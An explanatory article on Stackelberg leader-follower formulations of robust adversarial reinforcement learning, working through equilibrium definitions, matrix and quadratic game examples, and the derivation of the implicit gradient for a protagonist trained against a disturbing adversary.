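# Stackelberg (leader-follower) formulations of robust adversarial reinforcement learning

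## What are the two players, and what does it mean for one to move first?

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a control policy against a second learned policy that disturbs it. The aim is a robot or vehicle controller that still works when friction, load or the behaviour of other drivers differs from the simulation. Most RARL methods treat the two policies as players that move at the same time. In Stackelberg formulations, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds to it. Proponents expect this ordering to make training more stable and the resulting policies less conservative.

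### Policies, returns and gradients

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities), takes an action (the torques at its joints) and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, which usually outputs a probability distribution over actions from which the agent samples. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Training searches for the θ that maximises the expected return J(θ).

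Policy gradient methods do this by small steps uphill. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where R is the return of an episode and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The update θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), with learning rate η, makes the actions of high-return episodes more likely. The method needs no formula for the physics, only samples. For the same reason its result is tied to the environment that produced the samples, and a robot that learned to walk on carpet may fall on ice.

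### The protagonist and the adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating such mismatches as forces. Extra friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground. A policy that withstands every push up to some size should also withstand a change of surface. The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for worst-case disturbances, and Morimoto and Doya applied it to reinforcement learning in 2005. There are too many possible disturbances to sample them all, so Pinto and colleagues train a second policy to find the harmful ones.

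The protagonist is the policy meant for use, with parameters θ, and the adversary is the policy that disturbs it, with parameters ψ. At every time step, both observe the state and act, and the next state and reward depend on both actions. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. The protagonist's expected return, J(θ,ψ), therefore depends on both sets of parameters.

In the original experiments, the adversary applied forces to parts of five simulated machines: the pole of an inverted pendulum, the torso and both feet of a two-legged runner, the centre of a swimmer, the single foot of a hopper, and both feet of a walker. Pinto and colleagues note that in a simulator the designer can also let the adversary change a friction coefficient or a mass mid-episode, which the protagonist cannot do. A later paper, *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified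 Environments* (2022), cites adversaries that alter the environment's dynamics, the protagonist's actions or its observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), Huang, Xu and colleagues let the adversary control how aggressively another car drives on a motorway in one task, and in another a delay of 0 to 10 time steps before a spacecraft's engines respond.

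RARL trains the two in alternation:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, collect episodes, and update θ to raise the return. Repeat for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed, collect new episodes, and update ψ to lower the return. Repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Go back to step 1, until training converges or the budget runs out.

Each player's update treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so step 1 does not account for what the adversary will do in step 2.

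Pinto and colleagues trained 50 protagonists per task from different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by the same optimiser without an adversary. The RARL policies kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the friction at test time differed from training. With no disturbance, they also scored higher on average across seeds on the four harder tasks. The best single RARL policy, again with no disturbance, scored higher than the best comparison policy for the runner (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), but marginally lower for the hopper and the swimmer. The experiment is good evidence for training with an adversary, but it doesn't test the order of play, since the comparison policies had no opponent.

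The designer sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. In the same paper, Pinto and colleagues observe that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary with enough force can always stop the protagonist from completing its task.

### Zero-sum games, best responses and equilibria

Pinto and colleagues define RARL as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a general-sum game, the players' gains and losses need not cancel, so an outcome can be good for both players or bad for both.

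A best response is the strategy that is optimal for one player when the other's strategy is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone. In the zero-sum case a pair (θ*,ψ*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every θ and ψ,

J(θ,ψ*) ≤ J(θ*,ψ*) ≤ J(θ*,ψ).

This is the natural notion of a solution when the players choose at the same time, each without sight of the other's choice.

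When one player moves first, that player, the leader, commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will see it and best-respond. The leader's best commitment and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. For neural networks, researchers settle for a local version, the differential Stackelberg equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, the leader's operator is the outer one, so the protagonist obtains the maximin value, max_θ min_ψ J(θ,ψ), if it leads and the minimax value, min_ψ max_θ J(θ,ψ), if the adversary leads. Pinto and colleagues take the two values to be equal, citing earlier results on games of this kind, and on that assumption the order doesn't matter.

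### A game with two rows and two columns

To see what the assumption hides, suppose the protagonist chooses between two gaits, A and B, and the adversary chooses between two kinds of shove. The entries are the protagonist's returns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 3 | 1 |
| Row B | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that neither player may randomise. If the protagonist leads with A, the adversary picks column 2 and the protagonist gets 1. If it leads with B, the adversary picks column 1 and the protagonist gets 0, so it chooses A. If the adversary leads instead, the protagonist would answer column 1 with A and get 3, and column 2 with B and get 2. The adversary therefore commits to column 2, and the protagonist gets 2, one more than it gets by leading.

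This game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation, and players who take turns to best-respond never settle. If they start at row A and column 1, the return is 3. The adversary switches to column 2, which lowers the return to 1. The protagonist then moves to B and gets 2, the adversary goes back to column 1, which lowers the return to 0, and the protagonist returns to A for 3. The cycle then repeats. If training stops at the wrong moment, the protagonist is left with row B, where an adversary can hold the return to zero. RARL takes gradient steps rather than complete best responses, so this example oversimplifies its training, but it shows the mechanism to worry about, in which each player responds to the other's last position. A protagonist that plays as leader compares the worst-case returns of the two rows, 1 for A and 0 for B, then picks A and stays there.

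The gap disappears if the leader can randomise. Suppose the protagonist plays A with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p against column 1 and 2 − p against column 2. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1.5. If the adversary instead leads and plays column 1 with probability q, row A yields 1 + 2q and row B yields 2 − 2q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/4, where both again equal 1.5. The value is therefore 1.5 whoever leads, provided that the follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) states the general theorem, due to Glicksberg, that for a continuous payoff on compact strategy sets, the order of play does not matter if both players can randomise.

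That theorem helps less in deep reinforcement learning than it seems to. It requires a random choice among many values of θ, and a trained network is a single value of θ even if it randomises its actions. How much this matters depends on what the adversary can do. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) analysed two adversaries that interfere with the protagonist's actions. The first takes control with probability α. They prove that some deterministic policy is optimal against it and that the order of moves makes no difference even without randomisation. The second blends its own action b into the protagonist's action a, so that the robot executes (1 − α)a + αb. For this adversary, they construct a case in which the best deterministic policy guarantees strictly less than the best randomised one.

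In a zero-sum game, moving first can hurt a player but never help, because the follower sees the leader's choice and gains only what the leader loses. For any θ and ψ, min_ψ′ J(θ,ψ′) ≤ J(θ,ψ) ≤ max_θ′ J(θ′,ψ). Maximizing the left side over θ and minimizing the right side over ψ shows that the maximin value cannot exceed the minimax value.

General-sum games can reverse this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example where the leader picks the row and each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

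| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row 1 gives the leader a higher payoff whichever column the follower picks, so in simultaneous play the leader chooses row 1, the follower answers with column 1, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to an even mixture of the rows, the follower is indifferent between the columns, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets 3.5. Randomisation explains only part of this gain, although Garrido-Merchán attributes all of it to randomisation, because committing to row 2 alone already draws the follower to column 2 and gives the leader 3. Commitment helps here because the follower has its own interests rather than simply opposing the leader, so the leader can influence its choice.

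### Why the protagonist should lead

Leading can lower the protagonist's return in a zero-sum game, but it matches the order of events in deployment. Jin and colleagues make this argument for image classifiers, where an engineer picks a classifier and an attacker who can examine it then chooses the noise that defeats it. Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where someone chooses the protagonist's policy first and the policy then runs in a range of uncertain environments. In the matrix game, the protagonist gets the return of 2 by seeing the column before it chooses, which a controller with frozen weights cannot do. Such a controller can still secure the maximin value, which is a lower bound on its expected return in every environment that the adversary could have produced.

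The phrase "I find one part of the argument weaker than the rest would suggest" is unnecessary because the weak point is plain enough.

Garrido-Merchán points out that the follower in a Stackelberg game has to observe the leader's commitment. An attacker may study a controller before striking, and other drivers adapt to a car they can see, but wind and worn tyres don't respond to the policy at all. The worst-case lower bound on the policy's performance still holds for such disturbances, though it may be far below what the policy will achieve.

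The deployment argument also leaves open how to train. Garrido-Merchán ties the answer to the relative speed of the two learners. If the adversary trains to convergence between protagonist updates, the procedure is a Stackelberg game with the protagonist as leader; if both update at the same rate, it is a simultaneous game. On this reading, the leader is the player whose updates the other has time to respond to, regardless of which one the program updates first. RARL's alternating scheme can therefore come close to either game, depending on how many updates each phase contains.

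### Three complaints against simultaneous training

Huang and colleagues make three criticisms of treating RARL as a simultaneous zero-sum game, and propose a general-sum leader-follower formulation, RRL-Stack, to address them. Experiments could support or refute each criticism.

Huang and colleagues object that existing methods ignore the order of play. Most seek a Nash equilibrium, although deployment is sequential. They concede that Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide in many zero-sum games, but argue that this no longer holds with neural networks, because the return is then neither concave in θ nor convex in ψ. The matrix game confirms that the two equilibria can differ. The objection matters in practice only if methods that account for the order of play find policies with better worst-case returns than methods that ignore it.

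They also argue that zero-sum training produces overly conservative agents. An adversary rewarded for every loss of return will make the task unsolvable if it can, and a protagonist that always fails learns either extreme caution or nothing. Pinto and colleagues had already recognized this danger. Changing the order of play cannot fix it. In the matrix game, the protagonist that moves first chooses the safe row and gets a return of 1, so moving first in a zero-sum game makes it more cautious, if anything. The solution has to be a change to the adversary's objective or a limit on its powers. RRL-Stack changes both the objective and the order of play, so comparing it with plain RARL cannot show which change was responsible for any improvement.

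The remaining complaint is that training is unstable. In gradient descent-ascent (GDA), each player follows the gradient of its own objective and treats the other's parameters as fixed, but the adversary's updates keep changing the protagonist's environment. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found instability even in linear-quadratic systems, the simplest standard problems in control theory. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also pose RARL as a zero-sum game and still report unstable optimisation, with a simulated walker that spends much of its training close to the ground and barely moving. They attribute much of this to excessive force, which ordering the updates would not reduce. A fair test of the ordering would keep the adversary's objective and powers constant and change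 only whether the protagonist's update anticipates the adversary's response.

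## What counts as a solution, and when does the order of play change it?

In the matrix game of two gaits and two shoves, the protagonist found its best commitment by comparing two numbers. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, so nobody can list its options, let alone the adversary's response to each. Researchers therefore define solutions in two ways. Global definitions describe the outcome researchers want, while local definitions describe points that a gradient method might reach and that can be checked with a few derivatives.

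### The Stackelberg equilibrium and the problem of ties

Let J(θ,ψ) be the protagonist's expected return, as before, and let J_adv(θ,ψ) be the quantity that the adversary maximises. In a zero-sum game, J_adv = −J. The adversary's best-response set to a policy θ is

R(θ) = { ψ : J_adv(θ,ψ) ≥ J_adv(θ,ψ′) for every ψ′ }.

The pair (θ*,ψ*) is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the protagonist as leader if ψ* belongs to R(θ*) and, for every θ,

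min_{ψ∈R(θ*)} J(θ*,ψ) ≥ min_{ψ∈R(θ)} J(θ,ψ).

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) gives this definition for a leader that minimises a cost. Huang and colleagues adopt it for a protagonist that maximises its return.

The minimum matters when several responses are equally good for the adversary. Under this pessimistic definition, the leader judges each commitment by the tied response that hurts the leader most. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses the opposite convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

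In a zero-sum game the tie-breaking convention makes no difference, because all of the adversary's best responses give the protagonist the same return. In a general-sum game it can matter a lot. Suppose the adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret, meaning the best return attainable in an environment minus the protagonist's return there. If the best attainable return is 10 and the protagonist gets 4 in one environment, and the figures are 7 and 1 in another, the regret is 6 in both and the adversary is indifferent between them. A pessimistic leader then expects a return of 1, while an optimistic leader expects 4.

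Pessimism can also leave a game without an equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's general-sum example, the leader earned 3.5 by mixing its two rows evenly, provided that the indifferent follower chose the column the leader preferred. Under the pessimistic rule, the same mixture yields 1.5. If the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.49, there is no tie and it earns 3.49; with probability 0.499, it earns 3.499. It can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it, so it has no optimal commitment. The practical loss is negligible, but near-optimal commitments lie very close to the even mixture, where the payoff falls to 1.5.

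For zero-sum games, by contrast, Jin and colleagues prove that a global solution with a fixed leader always exists if J is continuous and both parameter sets are closed and bounded. A Nash equilibrium without randomisation may not exist under these conditions, and J = sin(θ + ψ) has none. The protagonist maximises J and the adversary minimises it, so an equilibrium would have to be a peak in θ and a trough in ψ. No such point exists, because J depends only on the sum and therefore curves the same way in both. With a fixed leader, the follower can set the sum to whatever value it prefers, so the return is −1 if the protagonist leads and +1 if the adversary leads.

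### Local versions of both equilibria

A local definition needs first derivatives (the gradient, or slope) and second derivatives (the Hessian matrix, which describes curvature). The notation M ≺ 0 means that the matrix M is negative definite, so a function with Hessian M curves downward in every direction. M ≻ 0 means that M is positive definite, so the function curves upward in every direction.

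A differential Nash equilibrium is a point where

∇_θ J = 0, ∇_ψ J_adv = 0, ∇²_θθ J ≺ 0 and ∇²_ψψ J_adv ≺ 0.

Each player is at a strict local peak of its own objective while the other stays still.

For the Stackelberg version, suppose that near the point the adversary has a smooth response ψ = r(θ), which solves ∇_ψ J_adv(θ, r(θ)) = 0. The leader's return is then J(θ, r(θ)), a function of θ alone. The point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if this function has zero slope and curves downward there, and if the adversary is at a local peak of its own objective. Fiez et al. and Huang et al. both state the definition with only the slope condition for the adversary, which the adversary's worst response would also satisfy. Fiez et al. add the curvature condition when they apply the definition.

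In a zero-sum game, Nash and Stackelberg equilibria have the same candidate points. Where the adversary's gradient is zero, the protagonist's return is also flat in ψ, so a small change in the adversary's response has no first-order effect on it. The leader's gradient is therefore the same whether or not it accounts for that change, and only curvature can distinguish a Nash point from a Stackelberg point. In a general-sum game, the protagonist's return usually still varies with ψ where the adversary's gradient is zero. The leader can then gain by influencing the adversary's response, so the two kinds of equilibrium may be at different points.

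### The curvature test in a zero-sum game

Take a point where both gradients are zero, and write A = ∇²_θθ J, B = ∇²_θψ J and C = ∇²_ψψ J. If the protagonist's parameters move by a small u and the adversary's by a small v, the return changes by approximately

½uᵀAu + uᵀBv + ½vᵀCv.

The adversary picks v to make this as small as possible. If C ≻ 0, its choice is v = −C⁻¹Bᵀu, and substituting that into the expression leaves

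½uᵀ(A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ)u.

The matrix in brackets is the Schur complement of C. With the protagonist as leader, the point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if

C ≻ 0 and A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ ≺ 0.

The condition on C means that the follower, the adversary, has found a strict local minimum of the return, so any small change to its disturbance would help the protagonist. The Schur complement, A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ, is the curvature the leader, the protagonist, faces once the adversary has responded. A is the curvature the protagonist would face if the adversary never reacted, and B measures how strongly a change in the protagonist's policy shifts the adversary's incentives. The product BC⁻¹Bᵀ measures how much return the adversary takes away by readjusting. It is large when the players interact strongly or when the adversary can change its disturbance a lot without raising the return much.

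A differential Nash equilibrium requires C ≻ 0 and A ≺ 0, without the interaction term. Since C ≻ 0, the product BC⁻¹Bᵀ can only lower the leader's curvature, so any point that passes the Nash test also passes the Stackelberg test. Intuitively, if the protagonist has no reason to deviate when the adversary's policy is fixed, it still has none when the adversary can respond.

Fiez and colleagues state this result for stable differential Nash equilibria, which are those that simultaneous gradient play returns to after a small displacement. In zero-sum games, the stability requirement excludes no differential Nash equilibria, because strict local Nash equilibria are always stable under gradient descent-ascent, a result that Jin and colleagues take from Daskalakis and Panageas.

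### A Stackelberg point that is not a Nash point

The reverse inclusion fails, and one parameter per player is enough to show it. Let

J(θ,ψ) = ½θ² − 2θψ + ½ψ².

For a given θ, the adversary sets the slope in ψ to zero, −2θ + ψ = 0, and responds with ψ = 2θ. The leader's return becomes ½θ² − 4θ² + 2θ² = −1.5θ², which peaks at θ = 0. The origin is therefore a Stackelberg point but not a Nash point, because with ψ fixed at 0 the return is ½θ², which the protagonist can increase by moving away from 0. A protagonist that assumes a static adversary would move to θ = 1 and expect a return of 0.5, but the adversary would respond with ψ = 2 and reduce the return to −1.5.

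Changing the coefficients shows where the boundaries lie.

| J(θ,ψ) | A | C | A − B²/C | Nash at the origin? | Stackelberg at the origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½θ² − 2θψ + ½ψ² | −1 | 1 | −5 | yes | yes |
| ½θ² − 2θψ + ½ψ² | 1 | 1 | −3 | no | yes |
| ½θ² − ½θψ + ½ψ² | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | no | no |

In the bottom row, the interaction is too weak for the adversary's response to cancel everything the protagonist gains by moving away.

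The middle game has no solution if the adversary leads. Whatever ψ the adversary commits to, the protagonist can raise its return without limit by making θ larger, so the protagonist has no best response. Bounding the parameters allows the two orders of play to be compared. With θ between −1 and 1 and ψ between −2 and 2, the protagonist's return is 0 if it leads. If the adversary leads, the protagonist always chooses θ = −1 or θ = 1, the adversary's best commitment is ψ = 0, and the protagonist's return is 0.5. Since the two values differ, this bounded game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation either.

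Simultaneous training can also settle at points that pass the Stackelberg test but fail the Nash test. Fiez and colleagues found this in some runs when they tried simultaneous gradient play from several starting points in a zero-sum game they had constructed with one parameter per player. They also proved that in any smooth zero-sum game with one parameter per player, a point that attracts simultaneous gradient play and has the right curvature for the follower must be a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Some non-Nash attractors are what a designer wants for a protagonist that will face an adversary able to respond, although earlier researchers had treated such attractors as training failures and designed algorithms to avoid them.

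The distinction disappears if J is concave in θ, because A then cannot be positive in any direction. Classical control problems often have this structure. For zero-sum games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and random noise, *Zero-Sum Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2021) proves that the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide under a uniform convexity-concavity condition.

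### Local minimax points, and what local tests miss

Jin and colleagues arrived at nearly the same local concept independently and called it a local minimax point, since their leader minimises. With a leader that maximises, a point (θ*,ψ*) qualifies if, for every sufficiently small distance δ and every θ and ψ within δ of it,

min_{|ψ′−ψ*| ≤ h(δ)} J(θ,ψ′) ≤ J(θ*,ψ*) ≤ J(θ*,ψ),

where h(δ) is some distance that shrinks to zero along with δ. The right-hand inequality means that the adversary cannot do better nearby. The left-hand one means that the protagonist cannot gain by a small move once the adversary has answered with a small move of its own.

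The definition uses a separate distance h(δ) for the adversary because the adversary may have to move further than the protagonist did. In the game J = ½θ² − 0.2θψ + 0.01ψ², the adversary's best response is ψ = 10θ, which leaves the protagonist with a payoff of −0.5θ². If the adversary could move only as far as the protagonist had, the protagonist would seem to gain by deviating, and the definition would wrongly reject the origin.

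When the adversary's Hessian is invertible, the strict version of this definition is equivalent to the differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Jin and colleagues' definition also covers adversaries whose Hessian is not invertible, and Fiez and colleagues' also covers general-sum games. The first extension matters for neural networks. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it does not change the network's behaviour. The return is flat along that direction, so C has a zero eigenvalue and the strict test cannot be satisfied exactly.

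A more serious problem is that the best global commitment can fail every local test. Jin and colleagues give an example that, rewritten for a maximising leader, is J = cos ψ − 0.2θψ, with θ between −1 and 1 and ψ between −2π and 2π. At θ = 0 the adversary has two equally good responses, ψ = π and ψ = −π. If θ rises slightly, the adversary prefers the response near π, and if θ falls slightly, it prefers the one near −π. Both changes lower J, so the protagonist's best commitment is θ = 0. Yet at θ = 0 and ψ = π the slope in θ is −0.2π, so gradient descent-ascent would not stay there.

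A robot that can be toppled from either side is a physical example. Its safest posture is where a shove from the left and a shove from the right are equally dangerous, and the adversary's best response jumps from one to the other as the robot leans. Definitions based on a smooth response r(θ) exclude this case. Jin and colleagues also show that some games have no local minimax point. They prove that the global solution is also a local minimax point if, for every fixed leader policy, all of the follower's local optima are equally good and the follower's objective is strongly curved around each. This condition is unlikely to hold when the adversary can choose between different kinds of attack, such as tripping a walker or pushing it over.

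### Why neural policies make max-min and min-max differ

If policies were unrestricted, the order of play would not matter in zero-sum reinforcement learning. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) restates Lloyd Shapley's theorem that every discounted zero-sum game with finitely many states has a single value. Each player can secure that value with a policy that depends only on the current state, as long as the policy can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state.

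This equality can fail for neural networks. Huang and colleagues blame a lack of concavity, but that only removes the guarantee of equality and doesn't by itself create a gap. Suppose the protagonist in the matrix game of two gaits plays row A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its return is not concave in θ, but the protagonist can still play any mixture strictly between the two rows, including the even one, so the value remains 1.5 whoever leads.

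The gap appears when the network cannot produce the mixture of actions needed to solve the game. Policies for continuous control usually draw each action from a bell curve whose centre the network computes. In the bounded quadratic game, with θ and ψ now standing for single actions, an unrestricted protagonist would choose θ = 1 or θ = −1 with equal probability. The interaction term then averages to zero, the expected return is ½ + ½ψ², and the protagonist secures 0.5 even as leader. A narrow bell curve cannot put half of its weight at each end, so the adversary responds to its centre and the protagonist's return falls back close to 0.

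Mixing networks instead of actions would restore the equality. The designer could train several protagonists and pick one at random for each episode. This is different from averaging their weights, because averaging a network that steers left around an obstacle with one that steers right may well produce a network that drives into it. Jin and colleagues calculate how many networks are enough to get within ε of the fully mixed value. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of the adversary's parameters and slightly faster than 1/ε². For an adversary with tens of thousands of parameters, the bound is too large to be useful in practice, although far fewer networks may be enough in a particular task.

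### Does the leader always do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium?

Huang and colleagues adapt a proposition from Başar and Olsder's textbook on dynamic games. If the adversary has exactly one best response to every θ, the protagonist's return in a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. For any Nash equilibrium (θ_N,ψ_N), the protagonist, as leader, could commit to θ_N. The adversary would then play ψ_N, its only best response, and the protagonist would get its Nash return. The protagonist's best commitment must give at least that return.

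Without the uniqueness condition, the pessimistic definition breaks the argument. In the game below, each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row 1 with column 1 is a Nash equilibrium in which the leader gets 3. But if the leader commits to row 1, the follower is indifferent between the columns, and a pessimistic leader must assume the follower will choose column 2, which gives the leader 0. The leader therefore commits to row 2 and gets 1. Randomising doesn't help, because the follower strictly prefers column 2 whenever row 2 has any chance of being played. If the follower broke ties in the leader's favour, the leader would get 3. Garrido-Merchán cites a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir to the same effect, that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as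 in any Nash equilibrium.

Read literally, the uniqueness condition never holds for an ordinary neural adversary, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the behaviour. This is harmless, since the proof also works if all best responses give the leader the same return. Non-uniqueness does matter when the adversary has two attacks that are equally good for it but hurt the leader by different amounts.

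The proposition gives only limited support to Stackelberg training. Moving first never helps in a zero-sum game, so there the proposition can only mean that the Stackelberg and Nash returns are equal. It doesn't apply to the quadratic game or the matrix game of two gaits, because neither has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. It also covers only global equilibria. A training run that stops at a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which is local, may well earn less than a Nash equilibrium elsewhere in the parameter space. Moving first can therefore help only in general-sum games, and only if the learner finds a good enough commitment.

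### Committing to a policy and moving first at each step

"The protagonist moves first" can mean two different things in a task with many time steps. One is policy-level commitment, in which the protagonist fixes its whole rule for turning states into actions and the adversary chooses its own rule in response. Huang and colleagues' formulation uses this meaning. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that such a commitment is equivalent to a larger game in which the first move is to choose an entire probability distribution.

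In action-level commitment, the protagonist chooses only its current action. The adversary sees that action and responds, the state changes, and the two play again. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, this step-by-step game has equilibria when it is zero-sum, and that they all have the same value, which value iteration can find. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), who present the robot-safety training method *MAGICS*, note that an equilibrium over whole policies is in general not an equilibrium of the step-by-step game, though the two can coincide in special cases.

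The difference arises partly from what the adversary sees. In the matrix game of two gaits, a protagonist that commits to an even mixture earns 1.5 against an adversary that knows the probabilities. If the adversary also sees the drawn gait before it chooses its shove, mixing doesn't help and the protagonist earns 1. When the protagonist's policy is deterministic, an adversary that knows the policy also knows the action. The two kinds of commitment then give the same value in a zero-sum game, if the protagonist can choose its action in each state independently of its actions in other states. Neural networks don't fully meet this condition because they use the same weights in every state.

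The other reason applies only to general-sum games, where a leader can gain by committing to an action that it would not choose once the follower has moved. Suppose the protagonist's car is in a lane that another driver wants to enter. If the driver waits, the protagonist gets 3 and the driver gets 1. If the driver cuts in, the protagonist can brake, which gives it 1 and the driver 2, or hold its speed and crash, which gives each of them −10. A protagonist that decides step by step will brake once the other car is in front of it. The driver knows this and cuts in, so the protagonist gets 1. If the protagonist instead has a frozen policy of never braking, the driver does better by waiting, and the protagonist gets 3. Such threats don't help in a zero-sum game, because any outcome that harms the protagonist benefits the adversary.

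This difference affects algorithms as well as definitions. A leader's policy can be computed by solving a small Stackelberg game in each state and working backwards, but *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that in general-sum games the result is not always the policy-level equilibrium. The leader's policy may perform poorly, because each round of the calculation is not guaranteed to improve it.

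A driver's threat never to brake helps only if the other driver knows about it; otherwise, the likely result is a crash. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) recounts a debate about imperfectly observed commitments that began in 1995, when Bagwell argued that a commitment to a single action can lose its value if the follower observes it with noise. Later authors replied that the leader keeps its advantage if it commits to a mixture of actions.

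A mixture is harder to observe, however, because the follower sees only individual draws. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that with finitely many observations the textbook commitment can be far from the best one, and gives a case in which the leader's advantage disappears. In Garrido-Merchán's game, suppose the follower watches 25 draws and takes the observed frequency of row 1 as the true probability. A leader that plays row 1 with probability 0.49 would average 3.49 if the follower knew that probability. But in about 46% of cases the follower will see row 1 more often than row 2 and choose the column that is worse for the leader, which lowers the leader's average payoff to about 2.6. If the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.3 instead, the follower chooses that column less than 2% of the time and the leader averages about 3.3.

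An adversary in training is in a similar position, since it learns about the protagonist's policy only from the episodes they play together.

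## How does the leader build the follower's response into its update?

A protagonist in training has no list of the adversary's best responses, but it can estimate how the adversary's response would shift if the protagonist's parameters changed slightly. It then adds the effect of that shift to its policy gradient. The sum is called the implicit gradient, or the hypergradient in bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

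### Deriving the implicit gradient

Start at a point where the adversary is at a strict local peak of its own objective, J_adv. Two matrices of second derivatives describe the surroundings:

M = ∇²_θψ J_adv and H = −∇²_ψψ J_adv.

M measures how much a change in the protagonist's parameters changes the slope of the adversary's objective. H measures how sharply that objective falls away from its peak, and the minus sign makes H positive definite there. Fiez and colleagues give the derivation for a leader that minimises a cost, and it has four steps.

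1. At its peak the adversary's slope is zero, and an adversary that keeps best-responding keeps it at zero as θ varies: ∇_ψ J_adv(θ, r(θ)) = 0.
2. By the implicit function theorem, if H is invertible, exactly one smooth response r(θ) near this point satisfies that equation. Nobody needs to write r down.
3. Differentiate the equation with respect to θ. The slope changes by Mᵀ because θ has moved, and by −H·Dr(θ) because the adversary has moved in response. The two changes must cancel, so Dr(θ) = H⁻¹Mᵀ. This matrix has a row for each adversary parameter and a column for each protagonist parameter.
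4. Apply the chain rule to the leader's return:

dJ/dθ = ∇_θ J + M H⁻¹ ∇_ψ J.

The first term is the plain policy gradient, which GDA uses. The second corrects for the adversary's response. In it, ∇_ψ J measures how the adversary's parameters affect the protagonist's return, and MH⁻¹ converts a small change in θ into the adversary's reaction. The reaction is large where H is small, because when the adversary's objective is nearly flat around its peak, its parameters must move far to bring the gradient back to zero.

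In the quadratic game from the previous section, J = ½θ² − 2θψ + ½ψ² and J_adv = −J. Here M = 2 and H = 1, so the response has derivative 2, which agrees with the best response ψ = 2θ. The implicit gradient is

(θ − 2ψ) + 2(−2θ + ψ) = −3θ.

The adversary's parameter cancels out of the protagonist's update, θ ← θ − 3ηθ, so the protagonist moves towards the Stackelberg point at zero wherever the adversary is, provided that the learning rate η is below 2/3.

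### When the correction vanishes

The table below shows the two terms of this game's implicit gradient at θ = 1, where the adversary's best response is ψ = 2.

| ψ | Plain gradient | Correction | Implicit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | −5 | 2 | −3 |

In any zero-sum game, the correction is zero when the adversary is at its best response, because the protagonist's return is then flat in ψ and the correction's last factor, ∇_ψ J, is zero. This is an instance of the envelope theorem from economics. The correction therefore acts only while the adversary lags behind the protagonist or has overshot, as in the bottom row.

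When the adversary has not yet reached its best response, the correction predicts how the plain gradient will change as the adversary catches up. In a zero-sum game, it equals the change that would follow if the adversary took a Newton step, which is a jump to the bottom of the parabola that matches the return's local slope and curvature in ψ. If the adversary is a small distance ε from its best response, the error is proportional to ε for the plain gradient and to ε² for the implicit gradient. In the quadratic game the parabola is exact, so the implicit gradient has no error.

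The forecast can also push the protagonist in the wrong direction. Newton's method steps toward the nearest flat point, which may be the adversary's worst response when H isn't positive definite. In the example from Jin and colleagues in the previous section, J = cos ψ − 0.2θψ, the correction at θ = 0.5 and ψ = 0 is +0.02, which raises θ. But an adversary that follows its own gradient will move to about ψ = 3.24, where the protagonist's gradient is about −0.65 and θ should fall. This can happen early in training, before the adversary has reached a local optimum.

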